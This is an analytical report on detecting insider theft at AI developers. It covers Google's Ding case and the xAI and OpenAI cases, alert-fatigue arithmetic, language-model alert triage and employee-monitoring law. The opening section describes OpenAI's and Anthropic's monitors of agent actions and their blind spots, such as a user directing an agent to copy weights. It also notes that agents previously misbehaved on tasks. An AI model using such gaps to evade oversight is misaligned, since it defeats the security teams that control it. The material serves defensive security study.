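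To test the monitor and other new safeguards, OpenAI repeated a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. OpenAI gave no detection rate or false positive rate. The model also may not have attempted the same actions when it repeated a task, so the test can't show exactly how much the safeguards improved detection.

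Anthropic has published more about the volume of its monitoring. An automated monitor checks every agent action on the platform before it takes effect. Mint reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, which is at least 21,000, or nearly 700 a day. A separate system examines activity afterward and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every 1,000 according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Further automated review reduces these to about 50 cases a week for people to examine.

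That is about seven cases a day, a similar workload to Facade's ten audits. The press accounts don't give the number of blocked actions that were harmful or the number of harmful actions that got through, so they don't establish the system's precision or recall. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators verify its safety practices and monitor key metrics.

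One advantage of agent monitoring over UEBA for employees is that the transcript contains the user's request and the agent's steps, so an investigator can check whether copying a checkpoint was part of the task. When a researcher copies a checkpoint, the storage log does not record the researcher's purpose.

These monitors would still be weak protection against a rogue employee. If he asks an agent to copy a checkpoint to a server he controls, the agent is following his instructions. A monitor that looks for disobedience may miss this unless it also checks whether he has permission to send the weights there. OpenAI's monitor alerts the user and lets him resume the session, which is reasonable when the agent is at fault but won't stop a user who is stealing the weights. Alerts about model weights would also need to go to the security team, and the user shouldn't be able to dismiss them.

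## Theft cases at AI developers and what raised the alarm

No AI developer appears to have published how many real insiders its monitoring has caught. A few cases have become public, though, and readers can work out from the filings and testimony when each person first took something, what raised the alarm and how long the company took to react. The fullest record concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019.

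### What the court decided about Linwei Ding

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires the thief to know or intend that a foreign government will benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the Chinese government.

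Ding's theft convictions still stand. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* That article puts the fine at $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

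The jury had to decide whether Ding stole trade secrets, not how well Google's monitoring worked. The evidence about the monitoring comes from prosecutors' allegations and testimony by Google's own security staff.

### A year of uploads

Ding worked on software for Google's AI data centers, and his job gave him permission to read confidential documents about their chips, networks and management systems. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he began uploading this material to a personal Google account on May 21, 2022, and continued at intervals until May 2, 2023. The Wire China, which covered the trial, reported that he uploaded 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 in the first three months.

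Ding had taken copious notes on his work laptop since his first day at Google, so any baseline of his activity would have included copying from internal documents. Facade, which Google already used, would probably have scored his reading as ordinary because the documents related to his job. His behavior differed from diligent note-taking only when he uploaded the notes to a personal account. That account was also on a Google service, so a rule that checked only which service received the files might not have distinguished his uploads from ordinary work.

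Google's security staff gave the jury two explanations for missing the uploads, the first of which was the volume of activity. The Wire China reports that each day Google's logs of company computer activity capture about 3 trillion data points, and its transfer-tracking software records 6 million uploads and downloads. At that rate, Google recorded about 3.5 billion transfers between Ding's first upload and the day it discovered what he had done. If each document counts as one transfer, his uploads were about one in every 2.8 million. Even Axelsson's very low rate of one false alarm per 100,000 events would have produced 60 false alerts a day.

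The second explanation was that Ding had copied text and images into new files, which no longer carried details such as the original author or folder. Matt Linton, a member of the security team that investigated him, testified that Google's upload monitoring relied on such details to flag activity. *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) also reports testimony that the copying removed information identifying Google as the source.

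The second explanation is stronger but incomplete. Copying removed the record of the documents' origin, but not the uploader's name, the date, the destination or the number of files. Those four facts are enough to keep a running total of each person's uploads to personal accounts.

Such a rule would raise false alarms. If 1% of staff at a company of 100,000 innocently sent more than 100 files a month, such as family photographs or pay records, to personal accounts, investigators would have 1,000 people to check each month. That is about 33 a day, more than three times the ten daily audits that Google allows for Facade. Limiting the rule to the 5% of staff who work with the most valuable designs would reduce the number to about 50 people a month, and would still have flagged Ding after his first day of uploads.

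### Why the file counts differ

Published accounts of the case give totals ranging from 500 to 14,000 files. Prosecutors alleged "more than 500" files in the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) and "more than 1,000" in the superseding indictment a year later, which contained a wider set of charges. By the trial, the government's total was 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) refers to over 14,000 files, almost certainly a mistake for pages.

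Prosecutors identified only 105 of Ding's files as containing trade secrets, and The Wire China puts the relevant material at 2,425 pages. Ding's lawyers disputed even those, arguing that the files were personal notes to help him remember his work and that much of the technology already appeared in Google's patents.

In December 2023, Google noticed another 66 files, which came from a later upload and are not included in the 1,255. The two groups total about 1,320 files. Google's monitoring flagged 5% of them before anyone outside the company intervened, though it did detect the thief.

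### An alert, an interview and a closed case

Google's logs recorded several events that could have led investigators to the main uploads. The table combines the indictment with reporting from the trial.

| Date | Event in the records | Google's response before the tip |
|---|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | 129 files go to a personal account | No known alert |
| August 19, 2023 | A product video goes from the work computer to a personal account, and Ding opens it to anyone with the link | No known alert |
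| December 2, 2023 | More files go to a second personal account while Ding is in China | Security staff notice 66 files |
| December 4, 6 and 8, 2023 | Somebody scans Ding's badge at his California office while he is in China | Mismatch missed |
| December 28, 2023 | Ding tries to open many internal documents, and the system refuses some | No internal alarm |

Monitoring worked on the December upload, which Google noticed within six days. Some of the 66 files contained information about employees, so investigators suspected that Ding was about to change jobs and recruit colleagues.

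Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, interviewed Ding by video on December 8. Ding denied that he was looking for other work. According to the indictment, he said the files were evidence of his work at Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, and Fuller closed the case. Ding didn't mention the earlier uploads or the company he had founded in China.

The volume of Google's logs can't explain this mistake, because by December 8 investigators were dealing with one named person who had sent company files to a personal account. They could have searched his transfer history alone rather than all 6 million transfers a day. But the search would have had to go back at least 220 days to reach the last of the main uploads and 566 days to reach the first, so a 180-day look-back like Microsoft's would have missed all of them.

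An interview was also a poor way to distinguish theft from carelessness. A thief and an employee who had made an innocent mistake would both probably sign the statement and deny planning to leave, so the likelihood ratio of that evidence was close to 1.

Ding kept his access for another three weeks after the case was closed. On December 14, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7. The Justice Department said he also downloaded the stolen documents to his personal computer less than two weeks before leaving Google, NDTV Profit reports. By that account, he downloaded them after the interview in which he promised that he no longer had them.

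### A badge in California and a laptop in China

Google had a system for detecting an employee who appeared to be in two places at once. Department of Justice prosecutors stated in both indictments that the company collected badge scans and the network addresses of employees' logins. According to the 2025 indictment, if an employee logged in from one place and their badge was scanned in another, the system would generate an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team.

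The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag that Ding's computer and badge were in different places. He had asked an intern to scan the badge periodically while he was away. One scan was on December 8, the day Fuller interviewed him. It was 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office.

The two accounts are compatible, because the indictment describes how the system was supposed to work and the trial report describes what happened. Prosecutors had reason to emphasize Google's precautions, since information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Neither account shows whether the system produced no signal or produced one that nobody acted on.

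The intern's testimony suggests why staff might ignore such a signal. She said employees often scanned badges for colleagues after Google began requiring more office attendance in 2023. If one in 200 of 100,000 employees had a colleague scan their badge on a given day and logged in from home, the comparison would produce 500 mismatches, and analysts would quickly learn to dismiss them. A mismatch between California and China is much rarer than one between an office and a nearby apartment, so the software could rank it higher.

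The upload had already given investigators a reason to look at Ding, and the badge scan contradicted what Fuller could see on his screen. Querying the badge system or phoning the office would have exposed the deception that morning.

### The tip that reopened the case

Ding resigned on December 26. Two days later, he tried to open many internal documents, including some he had no permission to view. This was unusual for a departing employee and the kind of behavior UEBA should detect, but The Wire China reports that no internal system alerted Google. That night, Google learned from an unknown outside source that Ding had presented a startup to investors in Beijing.

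According to the indictment, Google learned the extent of the theft on or about December 29. The Wire China gives the date as December 29 in one passage and the night of December 28 in another. If December 29 is correct, Google found out 587 days after the first upload.

Google's security staff suspended Ding's intranet access within an hour of the tip and searched his network history, where they found the uploads. But they had not yet locked his laptop when he entered Google's campus on a guest badge the next morning and deleted thousands of exported files from it. Google locked the laptop about half an hour later. Logs recorded the deletions, and the FBI later found copies of the files in his personal account. Agents searched his home on January 6, the day before his flight.

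Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defense intelligence official, called Google's handling of the insider threat "horrific." That is reasonable for the closed investigation but harsh for the failure to catch the first uploads, which involved authorized documents and files with no visible origin. Even so, the search that followed the tip used records Google already had, so the company had collected enough evidence long before it had a reason to review it.

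### Log reviews at xAI and TSMC

Monitoring seems to have raised the first alarm in a case at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI alleged in a civil complaint that its engineer Xuechen Li copied confidential files on July 25, 2025, and resigned three days later. It said it discovered the copying on August 11 during a routine review of logs. These are xAI's claims, not court findings.

If they are accurate, the company found the copying after 17 days, far sooner than Google did, but two weeks after Li resigned. A review at that stage can help a company recover its files or obtain a court order, but it comes too late to prevent the copying, and anyone who wants to sell or pass on a secret has had time to do so.

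Reviewing people who resign is still one of the cheaper ways to raise the low base rate of thieves among the people reviewed. Suppose 200 of a company's 2,000 employees leave each year, one employee a year steals something, and 80% of thieves resign within a month of the theft. If reviewers recognized every theft, reviewing all departures would find one thief per 250 reviews, compared with one per 2,000 for a check of the whole staff. At two hours a review and $125 an hour, the program would cost $50,000 a year. It would miss employees who steal and stay. It would also miss someone like Ding, who finished his main uploads almost eight months before he resigned, unless investigators looked back far enough.

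TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, reported a similar case outside AI development. It said in August 2025 that routine monitoring had detected unauthorized activity and led it to possible leaks of trade secrets. As with xAI, the claim that monitoring raised the first alarm comes from the company that runs the monitoring. Even so, both cases weaken the argument that logs are useful only after a tip.

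### A hidden recorder at OpenAI

The alleged spying at OpenAI shows a different limit, because the first evidence was a physical device rather than a log entry. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined the company in July 2025, of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room used for executive meetings and briefings with government officials. OpenAI's security team found the device plugged into the back of a television on September 30, 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9. He has pleaded not guilty to illegally intercepting conversations.

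Accounts differ on how long the recording lasted. Dnews' *Υπάλληλος της ΑΙ κατηγορείται ότι «φύτεψε» συσκευή καταγραφής σε αίθουσα συνεδριάσεων*, a Greek summary of the BBC's coverage, states that the device had been in place for two days when staff found it. But The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that, in a November 23 filing, prosecutors said they had found dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September. Security staff also found a second, similar recorder in Alfozan's bag on October 5. He may therefore have placed a recorder more than once, in which case the two days cover only the last placement. If prosecutors are right about the earlier recordings, the delay between the first one and the discovery was up to about four weeks.

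Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, reports that the recordings total more than 160 hours and that staff discovered the recorder during a routine check. Prosecutors say that Alfozan kept the recordings on his own computer and uploaded some to Dropbox, so logs of OpenAI's storage systems would not have recorded either step.

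He allegedly left some traces in OpenAI's software. According to Antena 3, prosecutors say he repeatedly asked Codex, OpenAI's coding and productivity tool, about the company's dealings with a Saudi AI firm and the Saudi communications ministry. After ministry officials visited on September 9, he allegedly looked for internal discussion of the meeting, including Slack messages.

Such requests are the closest thing to a UEBA signal in this case because they concern information outside an engineer's usual work and the tool can record both the question and the files it opens. On their own, though, they would be weak evidence, because Alfozan is a Saudi citizen who had hosted a round table attended by the Saudi communications minister and could have had social or professional reasons to ask. His lawyers deny any covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as a tinkerer who was too curious.

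A physical search raised the alarm, and monitoring records then helped identify a suspect. OpenAI said it used its own AI models to learn where the device came from and which employee had placed it. Investigators also used security camera footage to connect him to the room.

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring only if its monitoring would have detected such access. In November, prosecutors said his phone contained a photograph of a confidential document, apparently the terms of a partnership with another company. Photographing a document leaves no transfer record, even if the company logs every time someone opens it.

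### How long discovery took

The table compares the four cases at AI developers. In three of them, the person involved was an employee. In the fourth, outside researchers from Hacktron AI took over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and acted through that stolen access.

| | Ding, Google | Li, xAI | Alfozan, OpenAI | Hacktron, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing of the claims | Convicted of trade-secret theft, appealing | Alleged in a civil complaint | Charged, pleaded not guilty | Described by the researchers, acknowledged by OpenAI |
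| Existing access | Confidential documents needed for his job | xAI's internal files | OpenAI's offices and internal tools | None of their own |
| First taking or intrusion | May 21, 2022 | July 25, 2025 | September 2026 | July 2026 |
| First known alarm | Upload alert in December 2023 | Routine log review | Physical check of a room | The researchers' own report |
| What exposed the main activity | Outside tip and log search | The same review | The same check | The same report |
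| Delay until then | 587 days | 17 days | Two days to about four weeks | Not public |

Google took about 560 days to notice any of Ding's uploads, largely because its monitoring didn't recognize the copied files. It took up to 27 more days to discover the rest because an investigator accepted Ding's explanation. Better anomaly scores might have shortened the first delay. Shortening the second would have required a rule that investigators search a person's full transfer history before closing any case involving an upload to a personal account.

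Even the shorter delays are long compared with the time a theft takes. At a steady one gigabit per second, a person can copy a one-terabyte checkpoint in a little over two hours. To stop a theft of weights, the alarm has to come before or during the copying, so a company that reviews its logs every two weeks would learn of the theft too late.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

None of these cases has established a theft of model weights. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, the secrets Ding took concerned chips, data center systems and the software that runs them. xAI's claims against Li are allegations. Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with eavesdropping, and OpenAI told Reuters that the code repository Hacktron reached contains no weights. The cases provide some evidence of how companies detect the theft of documents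 and conversations, but much less of how they would detect a researcher copying a checkpoint.

Ding's theft is hard to compare with the theft of a model checkpoint, if only because of the difference in size. At one megabyte per page, which is a high estimate, the 14,000 pages he took would occupy 14 gigabytes, or 1.4% of a one-terabyte checkpoint. A limit on outgoing data that would stop the checkpoint might never have affected him.

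Thieves who behave conspicuously are also more likely to be discovered. Ding advertised his experience with Google's computing platform on a stage in Beijing, and somebody told Google about it. Eftimiades, who tracks economic espionage cases, said he had seen similar conduct before, though "not quite as blatantly." An employee who quietly sold model weights to one buyer would give outsiders far less to report. If the buyer used the model only internally, outsiders might not even learn that the buyer had it.

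Prosecutors select cases as well. The Wire China describes Ding's case as the kind the Justice Department wanted to pursue, because it involved a critical technology, a major US company and China. The Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes the indictment of three engineers over secrets from Google and other companies, with data allegedly going to Iran, among other places. Someone who takes a training method to an American startup may face a private lawsuit or only be fired, and firings seldom become public.

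Recent detection delays can look shorter than they are because thefts that take longer to detect may not have been discovered yet. If another employee had begun stealing files on the day of Li's alleged copying and escaped notice for as long as Ding, their employer would not find out until March 2027. A list of known thefts compiled in late 2026 would omit that case but include one discovered after 17 days. Comparing Ding's 587 days with Li's 17 therefore can't establish that AI developers have become faster at detecting insiders.

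Secrecy can also make monitoring look worse than it is. When an alert stops an employee before the files leave the company, the employer may settle the matter privately because it has no victim to notify and no reason to go to court. Public cases would then overrepresent thefts that monitoring missed. Even if the three employees were a random sample, counting only Li's case as one where monitoring exposed the main activity would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for monitoring's success rate.

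Had nobody passed on word of Ding's Beijing presentation, outsiders would probably have learned of neither Google's first alert nor the theft.

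## What analysts and monitored employees report

In December 2023, a Google investigator closed the inquiry into Linwei Ding after accepting his explanation. Security analysts make similar judgments every day, usually about people who have done nothing wrong. Many analysts work in a security operations center (SOC), the team that reviews an organization's security alerts. Research on their work deals mainly with outside attacks, but much of it also applies to alerts about employees.

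### Wrong alarms and correct ones with harmless causes

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC staff online and interviewed 21 at seven centers, five of which monitored other organizations' networks. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. One survey respondent said that 1 in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

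An incident responder explained that many of these alerts weren't mistakes. He distinguished a false alarm, where no security event occurred, from a "benign trigger," where the tool detects what it was designed to detect but the cause is legitimate. For example, a tool may correctly report an outdated version of Java that a company has decided to keep. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that benign triggers accounted for most of the 99%. This may explain why an earlier study found that analysts didn't consider false positives a serious problem.

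Senior managers forwarded the survey and helped arrange the interviews, so the sample wasn't random. Only two survey respondents used tools based on machine learning. The study is therefore good evidence that the distinction matters to analysts, but weak evidence of how often each kind of alarm occurs in UEBA.

### Why someone has to explain authorized access

Almost every harmless UEBA alert about authorized access is a benign trigger, meaning the software correctly reported legitimate activity. If it reports that a researcher opened a checkpoint for the first time, she almost certainly did. Better software can correct a log that names the wrong user, but honest employees will still set off alerts when they do something new.

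An analyst can often settle a malware alert with a technical check, such as comparing the file with known malware, but no such check shows why an employee copied model weights she has permission to copy. A scheduled job or an approval may explain the copying. Otherwise, the analyst needs an explanation from someone.

Even ordinary network alerts can require analysts to ask people outside the security operations center (SOC) for context. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a flood of unfamiliar traffic that the networking team at the next desk couldn't explain. It came from a new security tool that nobody had told the SOC about. SOCs that monitor other organizations often have to ask the customer whether something has changed.

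Asking about a person is more delicate than asking about a server. Asking an employee's manager may damage the employee's reputation even if she is innocent, and the manager may know only the official purpose of her work. Asking the employee directly may give her time to delete evidence if she is guilty.

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one SOC real alarms from their own workplace. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* reports that the employees correctly told true alarms from false ones in 83% of cases but could seldom justify their decisions correctly.

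If analysts were equally accurate on true and false alerts, they would escalate about 13 of the loose detector's 16 true alerts in the earlier example, but also 850 of its 5,000 false ones. When an analyst can't explain the suspicion, the employee also has little to rebut.

### Reviewing only the riskiest alerts

Risk-based alerting is meant to reduce this work by ranking alerts by what else has happened to the same user or machine. Uetz and colleagues' combined score ranked true alerts well on average. They also calculated what analysts would find by reviewing only the top 10% of alerts. The table shows the results for the two datasets with the smallest share of true alerts. For each dataset, the researchers set the score's weights using only the other seven.

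| Dataset | All alerts | True alerts | Found by combined score | Found by severity alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIT-ADS, network alerts | 9,186 | 44 | 43 | 28.6 on average |
| DEDALE, computer alerts | 1,819 | 51 | 50 | 7.7 on average |

In each case, analysts could skip 90% of the alerts and miss only one true alert. Missing one alert doesn't necessarily mean missing an attack, because an attack can trigger many. But even in the top 10%, only about 5% of the AIT-ADS alerts and 27% of the DEDALE alerts were true.

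Both datasets came from test networks with simulated users. Only one of the eight datasets contained real harmless activity, recorded over about six days on 44 servers at a software company. The combined score ranked the alerts from that dataset almost perfectly, but 12% of those alerts were true, a far higher share than a company could expect in insider cases.

The best version of the score also uses alerts that arrive after the one it is ranking, which delays the result by about 30 minutes. That is about a quarter of the time it takes to copy a one-terabyte checkpoint at one gigabit per second. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75, barely above the 0.72 for severity alone.

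The rarity of an alert type, measured over a day, scored 0.48, no better than chance. This is a concern for UEBA, which relies heavily on unusual actions, though the test did not measure how rare an action was for a given person. Most alerts in the datasets lacked a username, so the researchers grouped them by machine or network address.

Companies that use risk-based alerting have reported large improvements. In one case, the share of alerts that were real rose from 7% to 33%. Uetz and colleagues call such reports anecdotal, and they didn't test whether their own method makes analysts less tired.

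### Language models that sort alerts

A language model can read the evidence and close alerts as well as rank them. In Canale's simulated company of 200 employees, the model received each alert with up to 25 related events and closed those it was at least 70% confident were harmless. It removed 90% of the false positives it received, but it also removed between 31% and 44% of the attacks it received from the analysts' queue entirely.

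If the same rates applied to the loose detector, analysts would have two false alerts a day to review instead of 20, but they would have roughly a one in three chance or more of never seeing an alert about the thief.

Canale reduced these losses by limiting what the model could decide. Alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it was at least 90% confident. With Google's Gemini 4 as the model, the complete system found 61% of attacks in three simulated periods, with 5.8 false positives a day. The model ruled on 25 of the detected attacks and closed none. In three new simulations, the system found 57% and the model wrongly closed four.

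Detection fell to 17% on types of attack that hadn't been used to tune the system. The 0.9 rule also works best on conspicuous attacks. An authorized researcher who copies a familiar checkpoint would probably have a low risk score, so whether an analyst saw the case would depend on the model.

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied a language model in a working security operations center at a large US university. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts during 14 months of fieldwork and built an assistant that gathered evidence and drafted reports. It could read records but not change them, and a person made the final decision on every ticket.

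Six experienced analysts used the assistant on 108 tickets over the last few months, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets. The analysts kept some or all of its text in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in 67%, so they sometimes used its evidence even when they rejected its conclusion.

The assistant lacked local information. Of the 40 alerts it marked uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those involved the same kind of tunnel, which can make a private computer reachable from the internet. These tunnels looked suspicious in isolation, but analysts knew that students often set them up. An assistant at an AI developer would need similar information, for instance that the evaluation team copies more checkpoints before a release.

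Analysts initially distrusted the assistant. In the first four weeks, when it described its findings in words, they used it on only three tickets. After Banstola and colleagues added screenshots of the original records, use rose to 48% of all tickets in the last four weeks. The screenshots let analysts check the evidence without repeating each search. One analyst also asked the assistant where a suspicious web domain had come from and discovered that the assistant had invented it.

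The analysts estimated that the assistant saved 30% to 50% of their time. The three main users took a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes per ticket, including interruptions, but the researchers could compare these times only with the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took without the assistant. The analyst with the 20.6-minute median had estimated eight minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so that median doesn't establish a saving.

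The study also didn't measure accuracy independently, because analysts read the draft before reaching their own verdict. In all seven outright disagreements, the assistant called the activity malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. One was a clear error by the assistant, and the other six were judgment calls.

Laboratory scores are much higher. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly classified 98 of 100 alerts, missing two of 50 real attacks and wrongly flagging none of 50 harmless alerts. But a model with a true error rate of nearly 6% on harmless alerts would have a 5% chance of classifying all 50 correctly. With that error rate, it would wrongly flag almost 300 of the loose detector's 5,000 false alerts as attacks.

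Few researchers have tested such systems in real conditions. Of the 87 core studies covered in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), only nine used real SOC alerts or a working deployment. Most of the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analyzing incidents. Their main concern was that staff would rely on the models too much.

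### Surveys of insider-risk programs

The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a US association of public, private and academic organizations, cites a Cybersecurity Insiders survey in which 83% of organizations reported at least one insider attack in the past year. INSA's paper, *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), does not give the survey's sponsor, sample size or definition of an attack.

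The survey's result could depend greatly on how it defined an insider threat. INSA includes accidental mistakes and stolen credentials in its definition. If the survey did too, a company where one employee fell for a phishing email would count the same as one that lost its most valuable designs.

Self-selection can have as large an effect. Suppose half of all companies had an insider attack, and those companies were five times as likely as the others to answer a survey about insider attacks. The measured rate would be 83%.

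Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports that hundreds of security professionals surveyed by Vectra blamed false positives for burnout and missed threats. Vectra sells threat-detection software, so it benefits when customers are unhappy with their current tools. Analysts made similar complaints to university researchers, but Vectra's survey covers SOCs in general rather than insider-risk teams.

An AI developer deciding how many investigators to hire would need to know how long each case takes. The university analysts' estimates suggest about 15 minutes for an ordinary network alert. At that pace, the loose detector's 5,000 false alerts would take 1,250 hours a year, or about $156,000 at the earlier rate of $125 an hour. Cases that require interviews would take longer.

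Companies also need to know how long it takes to contain an incident, but an average measured from discovery can mislead. Google contained Ding's theft less than a day after discovering it, but more than a year and a half after the first upload.

### Whether monitoring deters or provokes misconduct

Monitoring can discourage an employee who expects to be caught. Partly for this reason, RAND recommends telling staff that the company records their access to model weights. But INSA warns that overly intrusive monitoring can damage morale. Neither organization measures how many thefts monitoring prevents or how much resentment it causes, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

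Even if resentment of monitoring causes no thefts, it could reduce detection, because employees may stop reporting concerns about colleagues. Suppose colleagues report 30% of thieves, and monitoring independently catches 5% of those who steal files they normally use. Together they catch 33.5%. If resentment reduces colleagues' reports from 30% to 26%, the combined rate falls to 29.7%, slightly lower than the 30% caught without monitoring.

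The risk is greater when companies monitor employees' moods as well as their use of files. INSA describes software that analyzes the tone of messages for signs of disengagement, and suggests that organizations consider how to use it responsibly. It cautions against treating every disengaged employee as a threat, but also says that organizations should notice every pattern of disengagement.

Some evidence suggests that unhappiness often precedes an attack. Greitzer and Ferryman cite Shaw and Fischer's study of ten insider cases, nine of which involved serious employment crises. In nearly every case, the person had shown signs of disgruntlement months earlier.

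But many honest people also have crises at work. If 5% of a company's 2,000 employees are in crisis, that is 100 people. If the company has one thief, then even if 90% of thieves are in crisis, each person in crisis has less than a 1% chance of being the thief. Offering them support would be reasonable, but treating them as suspects would harm far more honest people than thieves.

### Who bears false suspicion

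Greitzer and Ferryman describe the dilemma that arises when software rates an employee as high risk but the employee has broken no rule. Acting on a mistaken prediction may harm the employee and expose the company to a lawsuit. Confronting the person could amount to harassment and make a stressful situation worse. Security staff may want to restrict access at once, while lawyers may prefer to keep watching and collect evidence.

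Foreign-born researchers could be flagged more often even if the software never records where anyone was born. Suppose 600 of a company's 2,000 employees were born abroad, and 80% of them sign in from abroad at least once a year while visiting family. If 20% of the other 1,400 sign in from abroad, a rule that flags foreign sign-ins flags 480 foreign-born employees and 280 others. Foreign-born employees are then 30% of the staff but 63% of those flagged, even if both groups steal at the same rate.

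Feedback can widen the difference. Investigators who examine one group more often will find more of its minor rule violations. If the software learns from those findings, it may give that group higher scores. INSA warns that models can reinforce existing biases in this way.

Believing that some countries target AI developers does not justify suspecting everyone from those countries. If, as assumed earlier, 0.05% of staff deserve investigation, then even in a group with five times that rate, 99.75% would not deserve it. A company should check whether its alerts fall disproportionately on one group and investigate the records that caused them. It can also hide names during the first review. This adapts a safeguard that Greitzer and Ferryman recommend for testing predictive tools, in which only a few staff can connect coded identifiers to people.

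### Legal limits in the EU and California

EU and California law allow employers to monitor their systems but limit how they do it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an access log linked to an employee is personal data. The employer needs a lawful basis and a specific purpose, and may collect only what that purpose requires. Consent is rarely a sound basis because an employee may not feel free to refuse.

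The regulation also requires an impact assessment when monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, and restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects. A company that automatically suspended people because of an anomaly score could therefore violate the regulation. National rules can add conditions. In Germany, for example, works councils, which represent employees, have a say when employers introduce technology that can monitor staff.

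The California Consumer Privacy Act covers employees of large companies as well as customers. Employers must tell staff what personal information they collect and why, and may use it only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate. Employees can ask to see their information, with some exceptions. A separate California law generally requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation before anyone records it, so recording meetings is legally riskier than logging who opened a file.

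### Monitoring access to weights instead of everything

A company can avoid much of this intrusion by monitoring only access to model weights. It needs to know who opened or copied a checkpoint, where the copy went, and which job or approval explains it. None of this requires reading private messages or judging anyone's mood. The specific purpose also makes the monitoring easier to justify under rules on necessity and proportionality.

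Limiting access to the weights would bring fewer employees under suspicion. If only 100 people had access, a false positive rate of 1% per user-day would produce 250 false alerts a year instead of 5,000. Each of those 100 people would still have about a 92% chance of at least one false alert during the year. The company could explain the monitoring to them before they accepted access, and have a small team that understands their work review the alerts.

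Narrow monitoring works less well for protecting research secrets. Logs of weight access would not have shown Ding's uploads of notes or the recorder that prosecutors say Alfozan hid at OpenAI. A company has to monitor many more people, and more of what they read, to find an employee who collects training methods from code and chat.
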